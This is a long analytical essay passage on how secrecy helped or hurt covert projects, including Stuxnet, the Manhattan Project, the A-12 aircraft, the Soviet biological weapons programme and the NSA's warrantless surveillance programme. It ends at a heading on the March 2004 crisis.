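Stuxnet was a computer program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz between about 2007 and 2010. Its makers probably rehearsed the attack on a working copy of part of the plant, whereas the hostage rescuers never rehearsed their whole plan because commanders feared that somebody would notice. To keep the attack hidden, Stuxnet's makers spent extra money and time and gave up the chance to destroy hundreds of machines at once.

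Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Reactors need enriched uranium, and bombs need it enriched much further. Stuxnet infected the industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges and put extra strain on the machines. David Sanger, the New York Times reporter who uncovered much of the story, told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the United States and Israel had developed the weapon. Officials had talked to him about the operation, code-named Olympic Games, but neither government has formally acknowledged it. The Hudson Institute's *Nonproliferation and Covert War* recounts press reports that President George W. Bush signed a covert action order in 2007 for a wider campaign of sabotage, which may have included slipping defective parts into Iran's supply chain.

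Stuxnet's makers hid the attack itself as well as its sponsors. Iranian engineers could see that centrifuges were breaking, but the makers wanted them to think the centrifuges were faulty.

### Why the makers chose slow damage

In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the German control-systems specialist Langner (2013) found two attacks in Stuxnet's code. The first, in use by 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The second appeared in 2009 and changed how fast they spun. Both stressed the rotor, the fast-spinning part that breaks most easily.

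The first attack monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before they failed in large numbers. If it had kept going, it could have destroyed hundreds at a time, but Iranian engineers examining the wreckage would have found the cause fairly easily. Stopping early left weakened rotors that might break days or weeks later, during normal operation. Such failures would have surprised nobody at Natanz, because Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that had always been unreliable. In 2008 Iran even released official photographs of a control-room screen showing two centrifuges out of service.

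Langner estimates that losing every running centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran's programme by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage. Langner compares this with Pakistan, which lost 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. Slow damage also made Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. Sanger reports that managers who could not explain the failures shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired some of the scientists.

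Concealment also made the first attack fragile. It depended on so many details of the plant that a small change could have made it useless or caused it to crash where engineers would notice. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have disabled the attack.

The second attack was much simpler and less well hidden. The new version of Stuxnet could spread between computers by itself, and it eventually infected about 100,000 worldwide. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. The attackers still held back from mass destruction, since they left the plant's protection system working. But the attack slowed the rotors almost to a stop and sped them up again, which staff could have heard without their ear protection.

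Langner suggests that the attack may have changed because the first version did too little damage, or because its makers lost the access they had used to deliver it. He also thinks that new organisations took over and worried less about discovery, perhaps because exposure would show the world what American cyber weapons could do. He admits that nobody outside the operation knows whether the exposure was intentional. Lost access is the simpler explanation, because if the makers could no longer deliver the program to the right computer, it had to spread there by itself.

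### How much did hiding the attack cost?

Langner estimated that "well over 50 percent" of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. In the fullest version of his reasoning, quoted by the security specialist Schneier in *More on Stuxnet* (2013), Langner said that most of this money went into the first attack, whose makers had to build a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas to test it. The Forward's *Make Worms Not War* relays a New York Times report that the program's testers worked at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. This supports the idea of a test plant but does not indicate its cost.

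Langner's longer report reveals a weakness in the estimate. He writes that both attacks needed testing on gas-filled centrifuges, because empty ones would have behaved quite differently. The makers of a less hidden weapon would therefore have needed a test plant too, although they might have used it less. Suppose that hiding the attack took 60 per cent of the budget, and that the test plant accounted for a third of that. If an openly destructive attack had required the same plant, concealment would have added only 40 per cent of the budget.

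Langner also had no access to the budget, so the exact percentage is one expert's guess. He worked from the code, from photographs and film of Natanz, and from his knowledge of similar equipment. He told Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* that he did the analysis alone, without outside funding. His technical comparison is still good evidence that concealment was expensive, because he found the first attack about ten times as complex as the second, and much of the extra complexity served to hide the attack.

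### Damage and delay

The usual figure of about 1,000 destroyed centrifuges comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, which concluded only that Stuxnet could have caused the failures. Morton writes in a history of cyber conflict that the attack made nearly 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges unusable, while the New York Times put the loss at roughly a fifth. These proportions may describe the same damage, since 1,000 centrifuges would be 11 per cent of Iran's whole stock in 2010, including spares, but 25 per cent of those running that summer.

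It is harder to establish how many of the centrifuges Stuxnet broke. Nobody outside Iran knows how many of the plant's controllers it infected, and Iranian officials played down its effects. Langner concedes that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Stuxnet's makers designed the damage to look like poor reliability, so outside analysts now struggle, as the Iranian engineers did, to tell sabotage from ordinary breakdowns.

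Estimates of the delay vary even more. Lewis (2020) cites a delay of a year and a half to two years, close to Langner's figure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, collects more sceptical views. The political scientist Jon Lindsay thought that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily, and the researcher Ivanka Barzashka called the evidence of its impact circumstantial and inconclusive. The Cato Institute also notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

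That growth shows that Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but it is poor evidence about delay. Several of those years came after the attack was discovered, and the stock might have grown faster without the attack. Any estimate of the delay depends on an assumption about how well Iran's unreliable centrifuges would have run otherwise. Iran also kept thousands of spares, so a broken centrifuge did not necessarily reduce production for long.

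### Lindsay's two readings

Lindsay's "Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare" argues that the attack's complexity favoured strong states, and then only marginally. Many commentators in 2013 thought instead that Stuxnet had begun an age in which weak states could cheaply attack strong ones. Lindsay also thought that technical and social uncertainties would make such weapons less revolutionary than people expected. Langner partly disagreed, accepting that Stuxnet had needed a state's resources but arguing that attackers who did not care about concealment could use similar methods against easier targets.

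Lindsay later changed his view of Stuxnet's purpose. In *Age of Deception* (2025), he treats it as "secret statecraft", meaning organised deception for strategic advantage, rather than as warfare. As Healey (2026) summarises the argument in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, Stuxnet gave Washington an option between war and doing nothing, helped to dissuade Israel from bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and encouraged Iran to negotiate. According to a talk announcement from the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay sees the attack as one part of a set of campaigns lasting two decades.

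If Lindsay is right, counting centrifuges measures only part of what Stuxnet was meant to achieve. A modest but continuing slowdown could have been enough to persuade Israeli leaders to wait. Secrecy would not have prevented this, because Israel was a partner and could see the results, while Iran could not. But the evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence of physical damage. Israel had other reasons to hesitate before starting a war, and Iran had other reasons to negotiate, including economic sanctions.

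### Maschmeyer's trilemma

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the security researcher Maschmeyer proposed a general explanation of why cyberattacks so often achieve less than people expect. He classes them as subversion, in which an attacker secretly exploits weaknesses in someone else's system and turns it against its owner, much like a spy who takes a job in a factory and breaks its machinery.

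Maschmeyer judges such operations by their speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity combines how severely it affects each target with how many targets it reaches. Control is how far the attacker governs both the target system and what happens as a result. Improving one quality tends to worsen the other two, and an attacker can maximise at most two.

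Hidden access is fragile. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the system, so they make more mistakes and are more likely to give themselves away. Attackers who reach more computers give more victims a chance to notice them. Those who want precise control have to spend longer learning how the target works, and usually have to limit the damage. Soviet pilots could keep flying in Korea after the Americans had recognised them, but a hidden program rarely survives discovery, because the victim can delete it and repair the weakness.

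Stuxnet fits this pattern fairly well. It took about five years to develop, which would have made it useless in an urgent crisis. The first version was tightly controlled, but it did limited damage and may have reached few machines. The second version spread much further, and an antivirus company found it. Maschmeyer describes the spread as apparently accidental, while Langner argues that the makers expected and accepted it, because the program sent them information about the computers it infected. In both accounts, wider reach made discovery more likely.

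Maschmeyer tested the theory on five cyberattacks against Ukraine that investigators have linked to Russia. An attack on the power grid in 2015 took hackers 19 months, and Ukraine reversed its effects within six hours. A more ambitious attack on the grid in 2016 took 31 months, but Ukraine reversed it in 75 minutes. The hackers prepared NotPetya, a data-destroying program released in 2017, in six months. It did lasting damage on a much larger scale, but some of the harm was unintended. These results support the trade-off, although all five attacks come from one conflict and Maschmeyer attributes four of them to the same hacking group.

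Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, which matters most when an attacker's goals are important and urgent.

In his later review of Lindsay's book, Healey gives a more specific reason not to treat Stuxnet as typical. Many attackers do not need a particular target. Ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' data and demand payment, can attack thousands of organisations and profit from whichever ones pay, so losing access to one victim matters little to them. The trilemma is therefore more convincing for attacks on a single well-defended site such as Natanz.

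Healey also reports that the time between the first report of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026. He expects AI to give attackers an advantage in finding flaws. This could shorten one slow stage of a hidden operation, but Stuxnet's makers also had to learn how a particular plant's centrifuges behaved under stress, which required secret intelligence and physical tests as well as software.

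### Would an open attack have done better?

In his estimate, Langner treats concealment as a cost that other attackers could avoid, but Stuxnet's makers may have owed much of their success to it. They wanted to damage the same plant repeatedly, and they could do so only while its engineers did not know what was happening. Langner notes that Iran could have found the infected computers with a simple file search. In August 2010, soon after Stuxnet was discovered, Iran's telecommunications company cut the link that the makers had been using to monitor and change the program.

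However, he doubts that an open attack would have ended the matter at once, because protecting an industrial plant can take well over a year and the attacker might strike again in that time. By his figures, a single destructive attack might also have delayed Iran about as long as the hidden campaign did. His analysis therefore only partly supports the view that concealment caused the delay. It more strongly supports the view that concealment let the makers continue for years and confuse their opponents.

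An open attack might also have started a war. The cyberwar researcher Martin Libicki thought uncertainty about who was responsible helped explain why Iran had not visibly retaliated. But he pointed out that Iraq only complained after the open bombing of its Osirak reactor in 1981, and that Syria did not respond to a similar strike in 2007. Iran had stronger means of retaliation than either, including its ties to Hamas and Hezbollah, so their restraint may not show how Iran would have responded to an open attack.

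Iran's behaviour after the exposure somewhat supports the case for concealment. In June 2012, Sanger published his account of the American role. According to the documentary *Zero Days*, as described in The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?*, Iranian hackers wiped 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco that August and attacked American banks the following month. The timing suggests reprisal, although Iran may also have been responding to the heavy sanctions it was under by then. Either way, it did not respond with military force.

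An openly claimed attack would have served American aims, as Lindsay describes them, poorly, because it would have risked the war that Washington was trying to prevent. The low rate of damage was thus mostly an unavoidable result of secrecy, since faster destruction would have shown Iran that it was under attack. The makers' clearest mistake was to protect their secret too little. They left the first attack's code in the second version, where it no longer did anything. That code gave researchers their best evidence of an operation that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

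## Secret weapons development: the atomic bomb, the A-12 aircraft and the Soviet biological programme

Stuxnet's makers could study an existing plant, but people developing a new weapon often cannot tell in advance which facts will matter or which colleague knows them, and may take years to find out. Secrecy can slow them by keeping apart people who would have learned from one another. The American atomic bomb project nevertheless succeeded under strict secrecy during the Second World War, but the US Navy's A-12 attack aircraft never flew, and the Soviet biological weapons programme achieved less than its enormous size would suggest.

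### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Its commander, US Army General Leslie Groves, hid it from Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, and most of it from its own workers. Only Groves knew about the entire project, according to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

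Groves maintained in his memoirs that this rule also made the project more efficient, because people stuck to their own tasks. He was at least partly right, since an operator following a settled procedure loses little by not knowing its purpose. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists' work was only one of many critical components. Most employees were building or running factories. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women with no scientific training operated machines that enriched uranium, without knowing what the machines were for. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled that they outproduced physicists running the same machines, who kept stopping to investigate small faults.

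Researchers had more to lose from compartmentation. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in 1945 that it had delayed the bomb by about 18 months, because people in separate compartments could not combine what they knew. Nobody can check that figure, and Szilard was not neutral. Groves still remembered the researchers' troubles twenty years later in the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*. Another physicist, Edward Condon, resigned as deputy director of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, after about six weeks in 1943, partly because of compartmentation.

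The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on and obtained an exception for weekly meetings at which the senior scientists discussed the laboratory's hardest problems together. Groves, who worked well with Oppenheimer according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, tolerated this openness because it stayed "inside the fence". Los Alamos stood on a remote plateau, and the Army censored the mail and restricted travel. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that the laboratory's planned plutonium bomb would not work. Oppenheimer reorganised much of the staff around a different design within weeks, which would have been far harder if each group had known only its own part of the work.

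The political scientist Alexander Montgomery (with Eden, Egert and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, 2016) thinks Oppenheimer mattered less as a scientist than as a manager who minimised bureaucracy and encouraged exchanges between parts of the project. Groves dealt with the politicians and generals who supplied the money.

### What happened when workers learned more

In a 1975 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos, described an inspection of the Oak Ridge plant. His colleague Emilio Segrè had seen workers there moving containers of uranium solution without special precautions, and they intended to handle enriched uranium the same way. Army officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and assumed that the plant was safe because it would never have that much in one place. They did not know that a smaller amount could start a chain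 reaction in water. The radiation could have killed people nearby, though the reaction would not have destroyed the plant as a bomb would.

Feynman went to Oak Ridge and found storage arrangements that might have become dangerous. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned how the danger arose. The officers agreed, and engineers redesigned parts of the plant. The earlier secrecy had made the plant less safe, because a partial explanation had made the officers confident.

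Feynman also supervised a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines at Los Alamos. At first the Army did not tell them what the calculations were for. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain, the soldiers began working at night and inventing better methods. By Feynman's account, they had solved three problems in the previous nine months and solved nine in the next three, a ninefold increase in rate. Some of that improvement must have come from practice, and Feynman, who told the story thirty years later, may have embellished it. But the explanation added almost no security risk, because the soldiers already lived inside the fenced site.

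### The spies at Los Alamos

Groves's security staff practised compartmentation too. According to a history of American counterintelligence published by the Federation of American Scientists, Major John Lansdale ran a semi-secret group under the cover of another Army office. He asked each regional command to choose an officer who would report directly to Lansdale, bypassing the officer's own general.

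Soviet intelligence still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. Its sources at Los Alamos included the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and a machinist, David Greenglass. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Soviet agents had been reporting on the project for years by the time Harry Truman received his first full briefing on it in April 1945, after becoming president.

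Free discussion within Los Alamos probably widened what a spy could learn, but a stricter need-to-know rule would have done little to stop Fuchs, because he worked on the bomb design he gave to the Soviet Union. Better vetting might have stopped him. He had come to the project with a British team, and British officials had cleared him despite having reports of his communist past.

The secrecy around the atomic bomb worked against the wartime enemies. When British officers told a group of captured German physicists about Hiroshima, hidden microphones recorded their astonishment. No one can say how much of this success came from fences and censorship and how much from keeping employees ignorant of one another's work.

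### A closed team that built the F-117

In the late 1970s the US Air Force wanted an aircraft that radar could hardly detect. It turned to Lockheed's Skunk Works, a small and secretive design group in California, which first built two small demonstrators and flew them in Nevada. The Air Force ordered the full-sized F-117 in November 1978. The aircraft first flew in June 1981, and a squadron was ready for combat in October 1983.

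Kelly Johnson, who had founded the Skunk Works, told managers to restrict the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner". But his rules also required daily contact with a small military office and a monthly review of spending to date and the projected total cost. The Air Force officers responsible for the money therefore knew about the project. The engineers also saved time by using engines and other parts from existing aircraft, so the team's small size does not fully explain how quickly it worked.

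The secrecy did more harm after the F-117 entered service. Pilots flew only at night from a remote base in Nevada, then went home at weekends and switched back to a daytime schedule. Commanders worried about fatigue, and two pilots died in night crashes in 1986 and 1987. The Air Force acknowledged the aircraft in November 1988, and pilots could then train in daylight.

### The A-12 and the reports that few people could read

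The Navy's A-12 Avenger II was a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, unrelated to an earlier CIA spy plane with the same number. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) records that it was a special access programme from the start. In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract, which had a ceiling price of $4.8 billion and required a first flight in June 1990. They divided the engineering about equally between St Louis and Fort Worth. Northrop, which was already building the B-2 stealth bomber, was on the losing team.

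The A-12 had not flown by December 1990, when Pentagon cost analysts estimated that its development would cost $10.6 billion. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, complained that nobody could tell him how much more it would cost to continue. He refused to ask Congress for more money, and the Navy terminated the contract on 7 January 1991. GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991) put government spending on the aircraft at almost $2.7 billion.

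The Navy had signs of trouble long before. In July 1989 one of its cost analysts noted that, by one calculation, the contract would exceed its ceiling by about $200 million. Later that year the Pentagon's budget office projected a $500 million overrun and a one-year delay. The office's draft never reached the deputy secretary of defense because the secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it.

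In March 1990 Betti's deputy asked an experienced analyst, Gaylord Christle, to examine several special access programmes. Christle had never had access to the A-12's cost reports. He compared them with records from earlier aircraft at the same stage and concluded within a day or two that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling. The companies had sent the cost reports to the Navy every month, and the Navy had forwarded them every quarter to the secretary's office, where staff kept them under special access rules.

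Betti told investigators that he considered Christle very knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new to the programme because he had been denied access to the reports. Betti relied instead on assurances from the Navy and the companies, and did not tell Cheney how seriously his own staff disagreed with them. On 26 April Cheney announced that the A-12 would continue, though in smaller numbers. On 31 May the Navy ordered six aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the companies told the Navy that they would miss the first flight date, fail to meet some specifications, and exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

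Security rules also gave a contractor control over the notes of officials overseeing it. When Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics in January 1990, they had to leave their notes behind for a security review. The company lost one set and then decided that the notes had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General objected to any procedure that gave a contractor such control.

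### Secrecy or ordinary mismanagement?

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy as one of several causes, along with over-optimistic contractors and Pentagon officials reluctant to contradict their superiors. 19FortyFive, a defence website, adds that managers kept officials away, abandoned standard reporting and passed on information by word of mouth. However, Christle read written reports, so at least some of the normal reporting continued, but very few people who could interpret the figures were allowed to see them.

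The Navy's inquiry into the A-12, by its lawyer Chester Paul Beach, blamed people more than rules, concluding that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if officials had operated them properly. Special access rules did not stop the programme manager, the companies or the government auditors from doing their jobs. The programme manager received his analyst's warning but discounted it. According to an FAS summary, he and the companies preferred optimistic plans for recovering lost time and money. Government auditors stationed at both companies failed to carry out essential checks, and the Navy overpaid by about $227 million, which it later recovered.

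Open programmes also go wrong in this way. McDonnell Douglas exceeded the ceiling on its development contract for the C-17, an unclassified transport aircraft, by more than $1 billion. Mismanagement therefore seems to explain most of the A-12's failure. Secrecy probably prolonged it. With earlier access, Christle could have done his two days of work in 1989, and the Navy might then not have ordered the six aircraft. The cost figures would have revealed very little about how to hide an aircraft from radar, so the rules that kept them from him were poorly designed rather than necessary.

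The companies accused the government of a more serious kind of secrecy. In December 1990 they claimed $1.4 billion, arguing among other things that the Navy had withheld "superior knowledge" vital to their work. They later said in court that the government had not shared what it had learned from earlier stealth aircraft. This is plausible, since the Air Force did not admit that the F-117 existed until ten months after the companies signed the contract. But the companies also had billions of dollars to gain from the argument, and they had agreed to a fixed price for an aircraft they did not yet know how to build. The Inspector General regarded their claim as merely a proposal to restructure the contract.

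The secrecy around stealth aircraft prevented anyone from establishing publicly whether that secrecy had helped to ruin the A-12. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that a trial of the companies' argument would expose military secrets, so it ordered neither side to pay the other on that part of the dispute. The parties settled in 2014, and no court ever decided the question.

### The Soviet biological programme

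The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing such weapons, and then greatly expanded its programme to develop them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. The cover organisations included the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries and Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

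*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that hiding a bioweapons programme restricts the spread of knowledge inside it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a researcher at George Mason University, had interviewed scientists from the Soviet and American programmes, and she expanded the argument into a book in 2014. She estimates that the Soviet programme cost about $35 billion over sixty years. By the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American one, despite a twenty-year head start. It grew enormously in its last two decades but failed to reach its leaders' main goal for that period.

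Her explanation centres on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by working together and cannot fully write down. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan, 2016), a review of the book, compares this knowledge to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a manual. In an open laboratory, people pass it on by visiting, watching and talking to each other. Soviet scientists had little contact even with colleagues in their own laboratories. The institutes were often far apart, and the authorities avoided creating links between them so that no individual would know much about the whole. When one institute found a better way of working, the others seldom learned of it.

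Hiding weapons work behind civilian institutions also cost money. Philip Egert notes in his contribution to Eden and colleagues that covert programmes tend to choose staff for loyalty rather than scientific or technical qualifications. The Soviet secret police, the KGB, had representatives in the facilities, and fear made people less honest. Some scientists falsified results, and others followed orders they knew would fail. No outside scientist could examine the results and object.

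The best evidence that secrecy did some of the damage comes from within the programme. Nolan reports that success rates improved only when the government relaxed some restrictions and let scientists communicate more openly. But the government did this for selected projects it particularly wanted to advance, so they may also have received more money and attention.

The American biological weapons programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969, provides a partial comparison. Excessive secrecy also hampered it in its early years. It later allowed its scientists to talk to academics and other outsiders, but it never satisfied the military either. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames its low priority and poor coordination, which greater openness could not fix.

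### Did fragmentation protect Soviet scientists?

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and another contributor to Eden and colleagues, wondered how a programme as badly organised as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described could have achieved anything. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because scientists scattered across dozens of institutes could escape some of Moscow's interference. Scientists in Iraq's much smaller programme could not escape interference from Saddam Hussein.

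Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, because the KGB, the Communist Party and state-run trade unions watched them in every facility. She credited the programme's progress to a few directors and politicians who had overcome its structure. She also pointed to South Africa's programme, which was completely free of political and military control, and whose director used that freedom to enrich himself.

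Her reply is more convincing about how closely Moscow watched the scientists than about whether separation sometimes shielded them. It also makes the effect of secrecy harder to isolate. Soviet biology had lost many competent researchers under Stalin, when the state promoted the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories, and laboratories later suffered from shortages and power cuts. Former participants may also blame the system for failures that were partly their own. Secrecy was probably one important cause of the failures among several, and it made the others worse by keeping critics out.

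### What the Soviet Union gained

The programme's true scale stayed secret for nearly two decades, although foreign governments had suspicions. In 1979 an accident at a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but American officials doubted this explanation. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until the director of a Biopreparat institute defected in 1989. Kanadjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of the whole organisation, followed in 1992. After his account, according to *Nuclear blindness*, the United States and Britain believed the work was continuing and were certain enough to challenge Russia openly about it as late as 1993.

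The Soviet Union could not have run a more open programme without revealing that it was breaking the convention, so its decision to cheat made the loss of efficiency unavoidable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from this that the convention hinders governments that violate it by forcing them to work in hiding, even though it has no inspectors and critics often call it toothless for that reason.

### One site with free discussion inside

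At Los Alamos and the Skunk Works, most of the people who understood the problem worked in one guarded place. Managers could let them talk to each other and protect the secret by controlling who entered and what left. This fits the network model by Lindelauf and colleagues, which predicts that separating people is worthwhile only if an adversary who finds one of them can trace the rest. The A-12 programme had two main sites, and much of the country's stealth experience was outside both. The Soviet programme had dozens of sites and discouraged conversation even within them.

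Concentrating staff on one site works only if managers can first assemble the right people. Groves had wartime authority, almost unlimited money and a fairly clear idea of which physicists he needed, since nuclear physics had been an open science until about 1940. A state AI project on the Manhattan model would find this harder, because the field is already divided among rival firms. A project that needs factories also rarely fits on one site, and Oak Ridge showed that people at the other sites have to know enough to recognise a danger.

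Even a well-informed closed team can deceive itself. Lockheed's engineers could check their work by flying two demonstrators, and the scientists at Los Alamos tested their plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, three weeks before the attack on Hiroshima. The A-12's managers spent three years without an aircraft to fly, so they based their claims of progress on forecasts. A secret project that cannot test its product early has a greater need for an outsider with a security clearance who can read the reports and has no stake in the outcome.

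## The President's Surveillance Program, 2001 to 2007: secrecy from lawyers, users and overseers

Very few people who could interpret the A-12's cost reports saw them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House similarly restricted access to the President's Surveillance Program, and the experts it excluded were mostly lawyers. Under the programme, the NSA intercepted communications without the court orders that a 1978 statute seemed to require. For the first twenty months, only one Justice Department lawyer assessed whether this was legal. American law provides several checks on secret activity, but most of them depend on officials giving reviewers access.

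### Who may check a secret programme

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that a covert action supports an identifiable foreign policy aim and is important to national security. In an emergency, the finding can be written within 48 hours of the decision. A finding cannot approve an action that has already taken place, or authorise anyone to violate the Constitution or a statute.

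The president normally has to send the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts. The committees can then ask for documents, including the legal basis, although agencies have some discretion to protect sensitive sources and methods. In extraordinary circumstances the president may instead tell only the "Gang of Eight": the senior member of each party on the two committees and the party leaders in both chambers. Congress created this exception in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. Since 2010, a president who uses it must give the other committee members a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the president must either show them the finding itself or explain to the eight why that is still not possible.

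The eight leaders may learn of an action without being able to judge it. Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that they could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they had heard with committee colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that congressional researchers found these restrictions to be more a convention than a legal requirement.

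The rules on covert action exclude activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, so they did not cover the NSA's programme. Before becoming director of national intelligence in 2009, Dennis Blair told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the programme was not covert action. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the White House therefore should not have limited notice of it to the eight members of Congress known as the Gang of Eight.

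The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 set up a secret court to approve wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. Its judges usually hear only the government's side. They can question an application, but they cannot review surveillance that the government never brings to them.

Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and can normally see the agencies' records, but they may first need special permission for a tightly held programme. Anyone who wants to check how an agency uses AI on a classified network may need special permission too. Inspectors general also have little power over the White House. The NSA Office of the Inspector General asked the White House for records of meetings about the surveillance programme but had received no answer when it published its findings.

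### What the NSA collected and who knew

Most of what is public about the programme comes from a review that Congress ordered in 2008. The Inspectors General of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) carried it out. The full report was secret until April 2015, when the government released a censored version to The New York Times, which had sued for it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2016) restored a few more passages.

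President George W. Bush authorised the programme, code-named Stellar Wind, on 4 October 2001. The NSA could listen to international calls and read international emails if it had probable cause to believe that one party was involved in terrorism. It also collected metadata in bulk, such as the numbers, times and lengths of calls, and used it to trace a suspect's contacts. The NSA estimated in 2006 that its analysts would see about one in four million of the telephone records it held. Bush renewed the programme every 30 to 60 days and signed 43 authorisations in all.

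David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, wrote the first authorisation with advice from the NSA's director, Michael Hayden. Neither the NSA's lawyers nor the Justice Department took part. The text allowed the NSA to intercept calls wholly within the United States. Hayden did not realise this until Addington mentioned it at their meeting about the renewal. Hayden replied that the NSA would not intercept such calls.

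Hayden could eventually delegate decisions about clearing operational staff at the NSA, FBI and CIA. But he needed White House approval to tell a member of Congress, a judge or his own inspector general about the programme. The inspector general did not learn of it until August 2002. Hayden's first congressional briefing, in October 2001, was for the four leaders of the intelligence committees. He and his successor gave 49 briefings to members and staff by January 2007, and Hayden recalled that nobody suggested stopping the programme.

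The surveillance court learned of the programme partly by accident. James Baker, the Justice Department lawyer responsible for applications to the court, noticed "strange, unattributed" language in one of them and realised something unusual was going on. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, he then insisted on telling the presiding judge. Until January 2006 the White House allowed only one judge at a time to know about the programme. The second, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, could read a letter about its legality at the White House but could not keep a copy.

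### One lawyer's opinion

Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the programme as legal on 4 October 2001, apparently the same day he learned of it. Four weeks later, John Yoo wrote the first legal opinion about the programme itself. Yoo was a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. He noted that his opinion had not gone through the office's usual review because the subject was so sensitive and time was short. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, did not know about the programme or that Yoo was advising the White House on it.

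Yoo misdescribed part of what the NSA was collecting. Jack Goldsmith, who later ran the office, suspected that Yoo had worked from the wording of the president's authorisations instead of finding out what the agency did. Yoo also argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to order such surveillance. He did not mention the section of FISA that allows surveillance without a court order for only 15 days after Congress declares war. Nor did he discuss the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, a leading case on presidential power in wartime.

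An NSA lawyer might well have spotted the factual mistake. But in 2003 the White House was still refusing to show Yoo's opinions to the agency's general counsel, and Addington also kept them from its inspector general. Ashcroft renewed his certification about 20 times based on Yoo's advice. *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2009) called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and his analysis factually flawed.

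The need to protect classified information does not explain why Yoo worked alone. In the same period he wrote opinions on the CIA's interrogation of detainees, which were also Top Secret, and for those the White House let another lawyer help him, a second deputy review the drafts and Bybee approve them. However, Goldsmith later withdrew the best known of these opinions as well, so a few more readers in 2001 might not have caught the faults in the surveillance opinions, since lawyers who share a client and a sense of emergency can all miss the same fault. Daniel Levin, who succeeded Goldsmith, told the investigators that it was very hard to say no to the White House in such conditions. He also thought it was easier to cut corners in an opinion that would stay secret.

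### The crisis of March 2004

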